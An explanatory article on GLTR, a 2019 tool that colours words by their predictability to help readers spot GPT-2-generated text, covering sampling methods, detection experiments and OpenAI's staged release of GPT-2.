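# GLTR and the detection of GPT-2 text during the staged release

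## GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

GLTR, short for Giant Language model Test Room and pronounced "glitter", is a web tool that helps a reader judge whether a person or a machine wrote a passage. The reader pastes the passage in, and GLTR colours each word by how predictable it was. To measure predictability, it uses a language model, a program that gives every possible next word a probability based on the words before it. A passage with almost entirely predictable words probably came from a machine. Sebastian Gehrmann and Alexander Rush of Harvard built the tool with Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research. It was online by 8 March 2019, when the blogger Janelle Shane described trying it in *It takes a bot to know one* on AI Weirdness.

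Three weeks earlier, on 14 February, the research company OpenAI had announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version for fear of misuse. That decision sped up an existing discussion about how to detect machine-written misinformation, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI for generating fake news could also help detect it* (2019). In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) argued more broadly that every advance in language models lowers the barrier to abuse, citing fake public comments against net neutrality that someone had already produced with a much simpler system.

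Better models also called for a different kind of detection. Strobelt told Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, that machine text used to be recognizable by its mistakes, but the clue was now "highly probable (and somewhat boring) words". The higher probability of a machine's words compared with a person's has to do with how software picks them.

### How a language model produces text

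GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are single tokens, and rare ones are split into pieces. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the model's vocabulary as 50,257 tokens. At each step, the model computes the probability that each of these tokens comes next, and the probabilities add up to 1. OpenAI trained it on WebText, about 8 million web documents (40 gigabytes of text) gathered from links on the discussion site Reddit that had a score of at least three from other users.

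The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from everything that came before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A program generates text one factor at a time. It gets the probabilities of the next token from the model, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The rule for picking, called the sampling method, is separate from the model, and the same model can produce dull, sensible or incoherent text depending on which rule is used.

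To illustrate the main methods, suppose the vocabulary has only five words and the text so far is "She poured the tea into the". The first column of numbers gives the model's probabilities, and the others give each word's chance of coming next under three other rules.

| Next word | Untruncated | Temperature 0.7 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
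| pot | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| sink | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.15 |
| saucer | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.07 |
| parliament | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Untruncated sampling takes the probabilities as they stand. Three times in a hundred, the tea goes into the parliament.

Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. A language model computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. A temperature t divides the raw scores by t before the conversion, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At t = 0.7 the power is about 1.43, which raises the probability of "cup" from 0.50 to 0.61 and cuts that of "parliament" to roughly a third of its former value. A temperature above 1 flattens the differences instead, but no word's probability drops to zero in either case.

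Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero and rescales. With k = 2, only "cup" and "pot" remain. Together they held 0.75 of the probability, so "cup" now gets 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67. The method discards "sink" and "saucer" along with "parliament", although either of the first two would have made a good sentence.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy for that. The developer sets a probability threshold, and the method keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches it. In the example, "cup", "pot" and "sink" add up to 0.90, short of the 0.95 threshold, so the method also keeps "saucer", which brings the total to 0.97, and excludes "Parliament". The advantage over a fixed k is that the number of words kept changes with the context.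 After "The Statue of", a model might give "Liberty" a probability of 0.96; nucleus sampling would then keep only that word, while top-k with k = 2 would also keep a second. After "My favourite animal is the", dozens of words are reasonable, and a small k excludes most of them.

### Why developers cut off improbable words

GPT-2 learned its probabilities from 40 gigabytes of text, but truncated sampling overrides them to make the output more fluent. Holtzman and colleagues tested the version with 762 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model acquires in training and whose count is the usual measure of its size. They gave it the opening of what had become OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Under untruncated sampling, the unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", which were quoted as saying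 "Lunch, marge." Beam search, the opposite extreme, looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability. Its output reached the name of a Mexican university and then repeated it over and over.

Untruncated sampling goes wrong because of what Holtzman and colleagues call the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together appear more often than they should. In the invented example, the tail is only one word at 3%, yet the chance of drawing "parliament" at least once in a hundred such draws is over 95%. Each stray word also affects the rest of the text, because it becomes part of the context from which the model computes everything after it. Holtzman and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is, on average, under the model's probabilities. They found that untruncated GPT-2 text was more surprising than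 human writing, while text from top-k sampling was less surprising than human writing, and GLTR exploits this second gap.

A theoretical explanation of why truncation works came only in 2023. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal (2023) proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that all the remaining ones have a true probability above zero, meaning that each could really occur at that point in the language. They also showed that a threshold unavoidably removes some words that could occur there too. People still use those words, so truncation produces cleaner text in which their absence can be measured. In 2019 developers seemed unlikely to stop truncating. Gehrmann and colleagues called these methods biased but apparently "necessary for fluent output".

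OpenAI also used top-k sampling. In a footnote to its GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said that the showcase samples were generated this way and that staff had picked them by hand. OpenAI also put larger batches of samples in its code repository, and one of the settings it used for them was k = 40, which excludes 50,217 of the model's 50,257 tokens at every step.

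### The announcement of February 2019

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Given an opening, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the samples were reasonable, but on technical subjects the model could do badly. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews, training it further on that narrower set of texts, and could then generate reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. A dishonest seller could use such a model to write fake reviews, even if only half of them were usable.

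The announcement named four malicious uses:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

All of these were already possible with human labour. OpenAI was concerned about cost and scale, and it grouped GPT-2 with synthetic images, audio and video as technologies that made fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a much smaller model, the code for sampling from it and a technical paper.

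OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It wrote that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce and publish its results, but that holding the model back would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. OpenAI promised to return to the subject publicly after six months.

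Some critics doubted that OpenAI's caution was sincere or sensible. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do the harm OpenAI described. An open letter in the magazine The Gradient called for the release of the full model, on the grounds that society had coped with Photoshop because everyone knew it existed. The comparison has some force, but it works better for a danger that people can learn to spot, and no one yet knew whether anyone could learn to spot GPT-2's text.

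### Four sizes in nine months

The February 2019 technical paper by Radford and colleagues described four sizes of the model, but the accompanying announcement offered the public only the smallest. In May, OpenAI released the second size and updated the announcement with a plan for "staged release", which it defined as publishing a family of models gradually so that people had time to assess the models' properties, discuss their implications for society and evaluate the effects of each release before the next. OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), similarly said that the intervals between releases left time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

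The May update also explained why OpenAI was releasing the second model but not yet the larger ones. OpenAI judged the second model's potential for misuse to be higher than the smallest model's but substantially lower than the full model's, and believed that many others could already train something comparable. Other factors included how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help this took, how soon others might replicate the work, and how much demand there was for good uses, though OpenAI remained unsure about several of these. Meanwhile, it shared the two larger models privately with partners in AI and security research, and hoped that work on bias, misuse and detection would give it the confidence to publish them.

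| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Figure in early documents |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 117M |
| May | 355M | 345M |
| August | 774M | 762M |
| November | 1.5B | 1542M |

The two sets of figures refer to the same four models. OpenAI later noted in its *gpt-2* code repository that the original parameter counts "were wrong due to an error". The "GPT-2 117M" that GLTR used is therefore the 124M model.

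When OpenAI released the third size, the 774M model, in August, it planned to publish the last one within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the new model could change that. Opinion on the staged release was still mixed. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had adopted a staged release for its own model, Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the approach, saying that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed.

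By the time OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, other groups had released larger ones. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, partly to provide a test case of a completed staged release and partly to help people detect GPT-2's output.

### What detection researchers had to work with

The February release was useful to detection researchers even though the largest model was withheld, partly because the small public model was closely related to it. Radford and colleagues had trained all four sizes of GPT-2 on WebText with the same vocabulary, so the small model's probabilities could stand in, imperfectly, for the large model's. On GLTR's website, Strobelt and Gehrmann wrote that they could recognise the unicorn story as artificial using a smaller version of the model that wrote it, and that access to the larger model would probably have strengthened the signal.

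They also had text from the withheld model. OpenAI's *gpt-2* repository held unfiltered samples generated at temperature 1 without truncation, at temperature 0.7, and with top-k sampling at k = 40. In each setting, some samples had no prompt and others continued a passage from WebText's test set. Gehrmann and colleagues used samples from the temperature 0.7 and top-k settings to test GLTR. OpenAI also supplied text to individual writers. Shane's post includes a Harry Potter scene from the full model that the company had sent on request. In May, OpenAI added a far larger dataset of outputs from all four model sizes.

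From these samples, researchers could study only the settings and openings that OpenAI had chosen. They could not fine-tune the full model or try to make it evade a detector, as a determined forger would.

The staged release also gave people who wanted to detect GPT-2's text time to study it. Nearly nine months passed between the announcement and the release of the full model, and for most of that period they could examine plenty of the full model's text while the general public could not generate any. GLTR was ready after only three weeks. By August, however, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the head start did not hold against everyone.

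## How GLTR flagged generated text

Gehrmann and colleagues based GLTR on the assumption that text generators draw too often from the limited set of words to which the model gives a high probability. Top-k sampling, low temperatures and beam search all favour the words the model ranks highest, and the fixed templates behind automated news reports do so less directly. On the tool's website, Strobelt and Gehrmann argued that people more often pick words that are hard to predict but make sense for the subject.

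An investigator who has the model that wrote a text can run the text through it and see how probable each word was. Investigators usually lack access to that model, but Gehrmann and colleagues hypothesised that another language model would work instead, as long as the suspect text also came from a large language model with a similar sampling bias.

### Three tests

The model that GLTR runs over a text is the detection model. At each position, GLTR takes this model's probabilities for the next token, looks up the token that the writer actually used, xᵢ, and computes three numbers:

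- the token's probability, p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)
- the token's rank, which is 1 plus the number of tokens with a higher probability
- the entropy of the prediction, H = −Σ p(w | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) log₂ p(w | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summing over every token w in the vocabulary

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token. For the five untruncated probabilities in the earlier tea example, the entropy is 1.83 bits. Five equally likely words would give 2.32 bits, the maximum for a vocabulary of that size. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.96 to "Liberty" after "The Statue of", 0.02 to "Zeus", and 0.01, 0.007 and 0.003 to three other words, the entropy is only 0.31 bits.

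| Text so far | Word used | Probability | Rank | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She poured the tea into the | cup | 0.50 | 1 | 1.83 |
| She poured the tea into the | pot | 0.25 | 2 | 1.83 |
| She poured the tea into the | parliament | 0.03 | 5 | 1.83 |
| The Statue of | Liberty | 0.96 | 1 | 0.31 |
| The Statue of | Zeus | 0.02 | 2 | 0.31 |

The probability and the rank both depend on the word the writer chose, but a high-ranked word can still be improbable. "Pot" and "Zeus" each rank second, but "pot" is an ordinary choice and "Zeus" a rare one. The entropy depends only on the text so far, so it is the same whichever word follows. Gehrmann and colleagues included it because they hypothesized that machine-written text gives the model a very familiar context, which makes its predictions of the next word overconfident.

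GLTR's developers also expected entropy to be useful in combination with rank. A person writing about Olympia will write "statue of Zeus" even though the model is almost certain that "Liberty" comes next, whereas the usual sampling methods rarely choose such an unlikely word. In their plots comparing New York Times articles with GPT-2 text, the articles contained low-ranked words more often, whether the entropy was low or high.

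### The display

GLTR shows the rank of each word as a colour. The default thresholds, which the user can change, are:

| Colour | Rank |
|---|---|
| Green | 1–10 |
| Yellow | 11–100 |
| Red | 101–1,000 |
| Purple | above 1,000 |

At each position in a text, purple covers the 98% of GPT-2's vocabulary that the model ranks as least likely, and green covers the most likely 0.02%. A second overlay colours each word by its probability divided by that of the model's most likely word. This ratio distinguishes "pot" (0.25/0.50 = 0.5) from "Zeus" (0.02/0.96 ≈ 0.02). Hovering over a word shows the model's top five predictions for that position and their probabilities.

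Above the text, three histograms summarise the whole passage, showing how many words fall into each colour, how the probability ratios are distributed, and how often the model's predictions were certain or uncertain. GLTR gives no verdict or overall score, so the user has to weigh the colours and histograms, and can also look at which words stand out. Strobelt and Gehrmann found that the informative parts of a text almost always appeared in red or purple, because surprising words convey the message.

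The public version offered two detection models, GPT-2 117M and BERT. GPT-2 117M was the smallest size of GPT-2. Google published BERT in 2018 and trained it to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. GLTR hides each token in turn and has BERT predict it from the 30 words before and the 30 words after. BERT could process much longer passages, but Gehrmann and colleagues saw only minor differences when they tried them. They built the software so that other researchers could add newer models and use the same display.

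Strobelt and Gehrmann's main example was OpenAI's unicorn story. Using GPT-2 117M as the detection model, they found no purple words and very few red ones in the generated part, and the histograms showed many high-probability choices and many confident predictions. A New York Times article and a scientific abstract had far more red and purple. They also ran a Nature abstract about the gene-editing technique CRISPR through GLTR, judged from the colours that a person had written it, and confirmed this with its first author.

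The unicorn story was a favourable case for GLTR. Radford and colleagues had picked it from ten samples, all generated with top-k sampling at k = 40. This setting limits each choice to the model's 40 most likely tokens, so GLTR would colour almost every word green (top 10) or yellow (top 100).

### How the sampling method shapes the colours

Top-k sampling with k = 40 picks every token from the model's 40 highest-ranked candidates. If GLTR uses the same model to analyse the text, with the same preceding tokens, it will therefore rank every token in the top 40. Green and yellow cover ranks up to 100, so the text cannot contain any red or purple words. Strobelt and Gehrmann published an example in which GPT-2 analysed its own top-40 text, and it came out "all green and yellow". The full model wrote the unicorn story, but the small model scored it. The two models rank words differently, which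 probably accounts for the story's few red words.

One purple word would therefore prove that a text did not come unedited from that model at that setting. The absence of purple and red is weaker evidence that the model wrote the text, because people write predictable sentences too, but it is stronger evidence in a longer passage. Suppose, to take an invented rate, that a person had a 10% chance of using a word outside the top 100 at each token, independently of the others. A ten-token sentence would contain no such words about 35% of the time, and a 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time.

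The guarantee fails if the forger removes the prompt, because the detection model then works from a different context and may rank the words differently. Gehrmann and colleagues raised this problem. The influence of a hidden prompt seemed to fade quickly in their informal trials, but they called for a proper study. The guarantee also does not hold for temperature sampling, which leaves the ranking unchanged and makes purple words rarer without ruling them out.

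Untruncated sampling removes the bias that GLTR detects. If the model gives the words outside its top 100 a combined probability of 8%, they will make up 8% of the draws. If the model's probabilities perfectly matched human usage, people would use those words equally often in the same contexts, and none of the three tests could distinguish generated text from human text.

Language models do not match human writing perfectly, and this error can make generated text less predictable than human text. Holtzman and colleagues measured perplexity under GPT-2, which is higher for less predictable text. It was 12.38 for human text, 6.88 for text sampled from the 40 most likely words at each step, and 22.73 for text sampled from the full vocabulary. A reader who took surprising words as a sign of a human author would rate the full-vocabulary text as more likely to be human than the text people wrote.

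The tests did better in a later experiment. *DetectGPT* (2023) applied them to untruncated text from the full GPT-2, using the same model for detection, and measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one.

| Test | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Average rank | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Average entropy | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

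Probability and rank clearly still distinguished machine text from human text. The result most likely differed from Holtzman and colleagues' because of the choice of human text. They used a part of WebText that OpenAI had held back from training. The news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and amateur stories in the later experiment probably resembled the model's training data less, so even untruncated machine text looked predictable by comparison.

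Entropy did badly. In the table, the researchers counted high entropy as the sign of a machine because machine text more often had the higher entropy. Gehrmann and colleagues had assumed the opposite, which held only for the stories.

### The classifier test

Gehrmann and colleagues ran two experiments. The first tested whether the numbers behind the display could separate real texts from generated ones without a human reader. They collected 50 texts from each of six sources. The human texts came from children's books, New York Times articles, and abstracts from Nature and Science. The generated texts came from the full GPT-2 at temperature 0.7, the full GPT-2 with top-k sampling at k = 40, and Heliograf, the Washington Post's system for writing up local sports results and governors' races. They did not use OpenAI's untruncated samples.

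The researchers then trained simple classifiers (logistic regressions) on two of the three human sources and two of the three machine sources, and tested them on the remaining source of each kind. They repeated this for all nine combinations, each with 200 training texts and 100 test texts. The test sources were always new, so the classifiers could not succeed just by learning the style of a particular newspaper. One classifier used only the average probability of the words in a text, and another used the share of words in each of four rank buckets. For comparison, a "bag of words" classifier used counts of the words in a text, ignoring their order.

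| What the classifier saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.63 ± 0.11 |
| Average probability, GPT-2 | 0.71 ± 0.25 |
| Average probability, BERT | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
| Rank buckets, GPT-2 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| Rank buckets, BERT | 0.85 ± 0.09 |

The rank buckets were more accurate and more consistent than average probability. Average probability's spread of 0.25 around 0.71 means that it separated some pairs of sources almost perfectly and others little better than chance, or worse. BERT did nearly as well as GPT-2 although it had generated none of the texts, which supports the idea that the detection model need not be the generator. Words outside the top 100 were strong evidence of a human author. They appeared 2.41 times as often in the human texts as in the machine texts under GPT-2's ranking, and 1.67 times as often under BERT's. Gehrmann and colleagues did not evaluate entropy as a classifier.

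The test was small, and its human texts may have made detection easy. Scientific abstracts are full of technical terms that a model trained on popular web pages would rank low, whoever wrote them. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) used web pages as the human texts instead in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, and the rank buckets did barely better than chance.

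### The student study

In the second experiment, Gehrmann and colleagues tested the tool with 35 volunteers from a university class on natural language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours, took a short tutorial on the colours, and then judged five more texts with them on. They had 90 seconds to decide which texts were real. Every set of five contained two GPT-2 texts at temperature 0.7, one Heliograf report and two New York Times articles. The texts each student saw in each round were chosen at random.

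The students' accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3% with the interface. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001) after the researchers controlled for whether a student was a native speaker and how hard the student found the task. Only 42.1% of the students said the interface had made them more accurate.

Gehrmann and colleagues described the unaided score as "barely above random chance", which is accurate if chance means a coin toss. But three of the five texts were fake, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60%. Unaided, the students scored below that, and with the colours they scored about 12 points above it. They probably did not know the proportion of fakes, so they could not have used it deliberately, but a tendency to answer "fake" more often would by itself have raised their scores.

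The order of the rounds is a more serious weakness. Students always saw the colours in the second round, after practising on five texts and taking a tutorial. The tutorial showed them a GPT-2 passage generated at temperature 0.7, the same setting as two of the three fakes in each round. Some of the 18-point gain may therefore come from practice or the tutorial. Assigning the texts at random rules out only the possibility that the second set was easier. A control group that took the tutorial and then judged the second set without colours would have separated these effects from that of the colours.

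Several accounts also misdescribed the students' scores, which measure accuracy over all the texts, including real ones. Harvard SEAS and Harvard Gazette's *Visual forensics that can detect fake text* (2019) reported that students identified about 50% of AI-generated text without the tool and 72% with it. The GLTR paper's abstract makes this misreading easy because it calls the figures a "detection-rate of fake text".

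Unaided, students caught fewer than half of the fakes, although their overall accuracy was 54.2%. They trusted 51.4% of the GPT-2 texts and 68.6% of the Heliograf reports, which means they caught about 43% of the fakes. Calculating from their overall accuracy and the 56.0% of all texts that they trusted gives about 48%. The published figures are not quite consistent, since the trust rates imply an accuracy of about 47%, not 54.2%. For the round with colours, Gehrmann and colleagues gave only the overall accuracy, 72.3%, so we can't tell how often students mistook real articles for fakes. That rate matters a great deal if the tool might be used to accuse someone of faking a text. Students could have scored 72.3% by recognising every real article and catching 54% of the fakes, or by catching every fake and mistaking more than two thirds of the real articles for fakes.

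The students also noticed repetition that the colours do not measure. The unicorn story repeats the name of its scientist, Pérez, where a human writer would sometimes use "he", and Heliograf's reports reuse the same sentence structure.

### Text from other generators

Both experiments used text generated by GPT-2 and Heliograf. In March 2019, Janelle Shane tested GLTR on a wider range of texts on her blog, AI Weirdness. A Harry Potter scene written by the full GPT-2 was mostly green, the color GLTR uses for the most predictable words, and a Heliograf article also looked predictable. The opening of the Murderbot Diaries, a science fiction series written by a human, had much more red and purple, which mark less predictable words.

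Shane then pasted into GLTR two product reviews from a model that Facebook had trained on Amazon reviews. One praised Anthony Hopkins's performance in an Avengers film and mentioned "the evil genius Bugs Bunny". GLTR's colours made both reviews look human. They did the same for a fantasy character biography from a small neural network Shane had trained herself, in which a character "was super connie couldn't be resigned to the church". She had set that network to a high temperature, so she tried again at a low one. The new text was repetitive and presumably very predictable to the network that wrote it, but it was only slightly more predictable to GPT-2 than the first biography.

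GLTR detects words that GPT-2 would have predicted. The low-temperature biography shows this most clearly, because another generator can stick closely to its own most likely words without matching GPT-2's. MIT Technology Review similarly concluded that a model may be good at spotting its own output but not necessarily that of others. Shane tried only a handful of passages and judged the colours by eye. Her own network also fell outside the hypothesis, which covered only large language models, and few readers would think a person wrote its biographies. The reviews are a more practical concern, because a shopper skimming a page might not question them.

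### Limits that the developers acknowledged

Strobelt and Gehrmann considered scale GLTR's main limitation. A person has to read each coloured text, so GLTR can help with individual cases but cannot search a social network for mass abuse. The reader also needs an advanced command of the language to judge whether an uncommon word makes sense in context. Gehrmann wrote in his dissertation, *Human-AI Collaboration for Natural Language Generation with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020), that GLTR "does not solve the issue of neural fake news" and proposed combining such tools with automatic detectors.

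Gehrmann and colleagues also recognised that a forger could vary the sampling settings from word to word to imitate human unpredictability. They guessed that forcing a model to use low-probability words would make the text less coherent and might leave other traces. Sampling without truncation does produce incoherent text, which partly supports their guess. But Holtzman and colleagues found that nucleus sampling, with a well-chosen threshold, could match the perplexity of human text while avoiding that incoherence. A forger could therefore bring a text's average predictability close to a human level by changing one setting.

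## Detection research and OpenAI's release decisions, May to November 2019

In May 2019, OpenAI published a dataset that let researchers measure on a large scale how much the sampling method affects detection. It contained 250,000 WebText documents that OpenAI had held back from GPT-2's training and about 500,000 texts from each of the four model sizes. Half of each model's texts came from untruncated sampling at temperature 1, and half from top-k sampling at k = 40. OpenAI also included samples from the version of the full model that it had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

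### OpenAI's two baselines

Clark, Radford and Wu of OpenAI built two simple detectors for other researchers to improve on. The first was a classifier trained on texts labelled as human or machine-written. It counted words and pairs of adjacent words, giving extra weight to those that appear in few documents. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Model that wrote the text | Untruncated | Top-k, k = 40 |
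|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355M | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774M | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5B | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Top-k text was easier to detect at every size, partly because it contained too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. Accuracy was about 15% lower for documents of 500 characters, about one long paragraph. Fine-tuning also made detection harder. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 70.2% on top-k reviews from the fine-tuned model, though Clark and colleagues attributed about half of that drop to the shortness of the reviews.

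The second baseline, a form of zero-shot detection, was closer to GLTR. It used a language model's probabilities and needed no training on labelled examples. Clark and colleagues computed the total log probability of a text under GPT-2 and compared it with a threshold. In a footnote, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* related this approach to GLTR, which showed people the same probabilities "in a friendly interface".

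The total-probability test was right 81.8% of the time on top-k text, well below the accuracy of the word counts. Like Holtzman and colleagues' perplexity measurements, it showed that top-k text was more probable than human text and untruncated text was less probable.

On text generated with top-k sampling, the smallest GPT-2 detected the full model's output as well as the full model did, so GLTR probably lost little by using the smallest model, the only one public in March. Clark and colleagues said they were interested in sorting the probabilities of individual tokens into bins, much as GLTR's classifier did with ranks.

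### Grover and self-detection

Also in May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence presented Grover, a language model that writes a news article from a headline. It has GPT-2's architecture and was trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used Grover to rewrite articles from propaganda sites. Paid raters found the new versions more trustworthy than the originals (2.42 against 2.19 on a three-point scale).

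Zellers and colleagues then fine-tuned several models as detectors, using 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones. For each detector, they chose the nucleus sampling threshold that made Grover's text hardest to catch. These are the accuracies on text from the largest Grover:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5B | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355M | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1% |
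| BERT | 340M | 68.0% |
| Grover | 124M | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 67.7% |
| BERT | 110M | 67.2% |

Grover's developers concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself. The headline accuracy of 92% exaggerates the advantage of self-detection, because the winning detector was also more than four times the size of any rival. Grover led GPT-2 by about nine percentage points among the mid-sized models and by under four among the smallest. In a further experiment, Grover also recognised news articles from the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy.

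To explain the lead, Zellers and colleagues extended an observation that Strobelt and Gehrmann had made about top-k sampling. Nucleus sampling draws every token from the nucleus, the most likely tokens that together hold a share p of the probability. If a person's choices follow the model's probabilities, the chance that all n tokens of a human article fall inside the nucleus is pⁿ. At p = 0.96, this is 1.7% for 100 tokens and 0.03% for 200, so a long text with no token outside the nucleus almost certainly came from the model. But a detector can use this only if it can locate the edge of the generator's nucleus. Another language model ranks the tokens differently and can locate the edge only approximately, which might be why BERT did worse.

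Without a cut-off, the forger has a different problem, because odd word choices build up. Zellers and colleagues found that the difference in perplexity between untruncated and human text grew with length. Detection was hardest at thresholds between about 0.94 and 0.98, where the cut-off removes most of the odd choices and leaves a less obvious difference from human text.

Zellers and colleagues argued that keeping generators private would leave the public with little defence, since an adversary could train a model like the largest Grover for about $25,000 plus $10,000 for data. Their experiments also gave some support to releasing small models first. When a detector had few training examples from the largest Grover, adding text from a smaller version raised its accuracy from around 50% to around 78%. OpenAI agreed that release helped detection, but replied in its report that it also enabled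 misuse and that defences were "not impenetrable".

### The RoBERTa detector

OpenAI published a much stronger detector in November, along with the full GPT-2. The detector was based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that, like BERT, is not designed to write text. OpenAI fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from WebText, and reported detection rates of about 95%.

RoBERTa consistently detected GPT-2's text better than a detector of equivalent size built on GPT-2 itself, which shows that a generator is not always the best detector of its own output. OpenAI called this result "in part contrary" to the Grover result, and *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) treated the two findings as contradictory. The experiments were too different to settle the matter. Zellers and colleagues tested BERT, not RoBERTa, on news articles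 with only 5,000 machine-written examples, whereas OpenAI's dataset had hundreds of thousands of web texts. Building the detector from the generator may help most when examples are scarce.

The detector's accuracy depended heavily on which sampling methods OpenAI used in training and testing. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in detectors they fine-tuned from BERT. A detector trained on top-k text was 87.6% accurate on new top-k text but only 42.5% accurate on text sampled without truncation, which is worse than guessing. One trained on nucleus samples scored between 77.9% and 81.2% on all three methods. OpenAI found that training on a mixture of sampling methods improved detection, including on text from fine-tuned models.

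Text from larger models was harder to classify. A detector trained on a large model's output worked well on text from smaller ones, but the reverse was not true, which was an argument for giving researchers the largest model's text. Longer passages were easier to classify, and accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 English words.

### Why 95% was too low

In August, OpenAI wrote that a detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy in real use, with very few false positives (human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written). Methods at the time had accuracies in the low to mid 90% range. In November, OpenAI still considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to be used alone.

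This is because people wrote most of the text online. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which a machine wrote 10,000 (1%) and people wrote 990,000. Suppose also that the detector is equally accurate on machine and human text.

| Accuracy | Synthetic posts caught | Human posts flagged | Share of flagged posts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
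| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

At 95% accuracy, about five out of every six flagged posts are by people. A platform that deleted every flagged post would remove 49,500 human posts along with 9,500 synthetic ones. It could require stronger evidence before flagging a post, but would then miss more synthetic ones. Many posts are shorter than 70 words, so accuracy would probably be below 95%.

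An investigator who suspects a particular group has an easier task. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings and tested the output with Grover's public detector. The detector missed most of the synthetic text but labelled nearly all the human text correctly. The researchers argued that if such a detector flagged even one or two percent of a network's posts, experts would have reasonable grounds for suspicion. This argument holds only if the detector wrongly flags far fewer than one in a hundred human posts, and their sample was too small to establish such a rate.

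In response, OpenAI proposed combining detectors with other evidence. A platform can see how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address, and a forger can't hide either by changing the wording. OpenAI also called for public education and human judgment, and it cited GLTR in support of human judgment.

### GLTR's place in the release decision

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* discussed GLTR under the heading of "human-machine teaming". It cited the student study as evidence that a visual tool helps people, and described the students as untrained, although they had been given a tutorial. The report added that it was easier to flag a text as very likely synthetic than to be confident that it was not synthetic. Janelle Shane's trials, in which GLTR made nonsense from other generators look human, supported this point. OpenAI concluded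 that people and software should work together against disinformation.

OpenAI also thanked Sebastian Gehrmann, among several dozen people, for comments on drafts. The four partners it named for its research on GPT-2 were Cornell University, the Middlebury center, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. GLTR's developers were not among them. The Texas group was studying how well statistical methods detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

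OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model:

- In a Cornell survey, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the 774M model that was already public. The 355M model had scored 6.07.
- OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had watched online forums and seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no code for doing so. It acknowledged that it might not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.
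- Withholding the model offered limited protection. Students at Brown University had already published a similar one, partly to show that they could.
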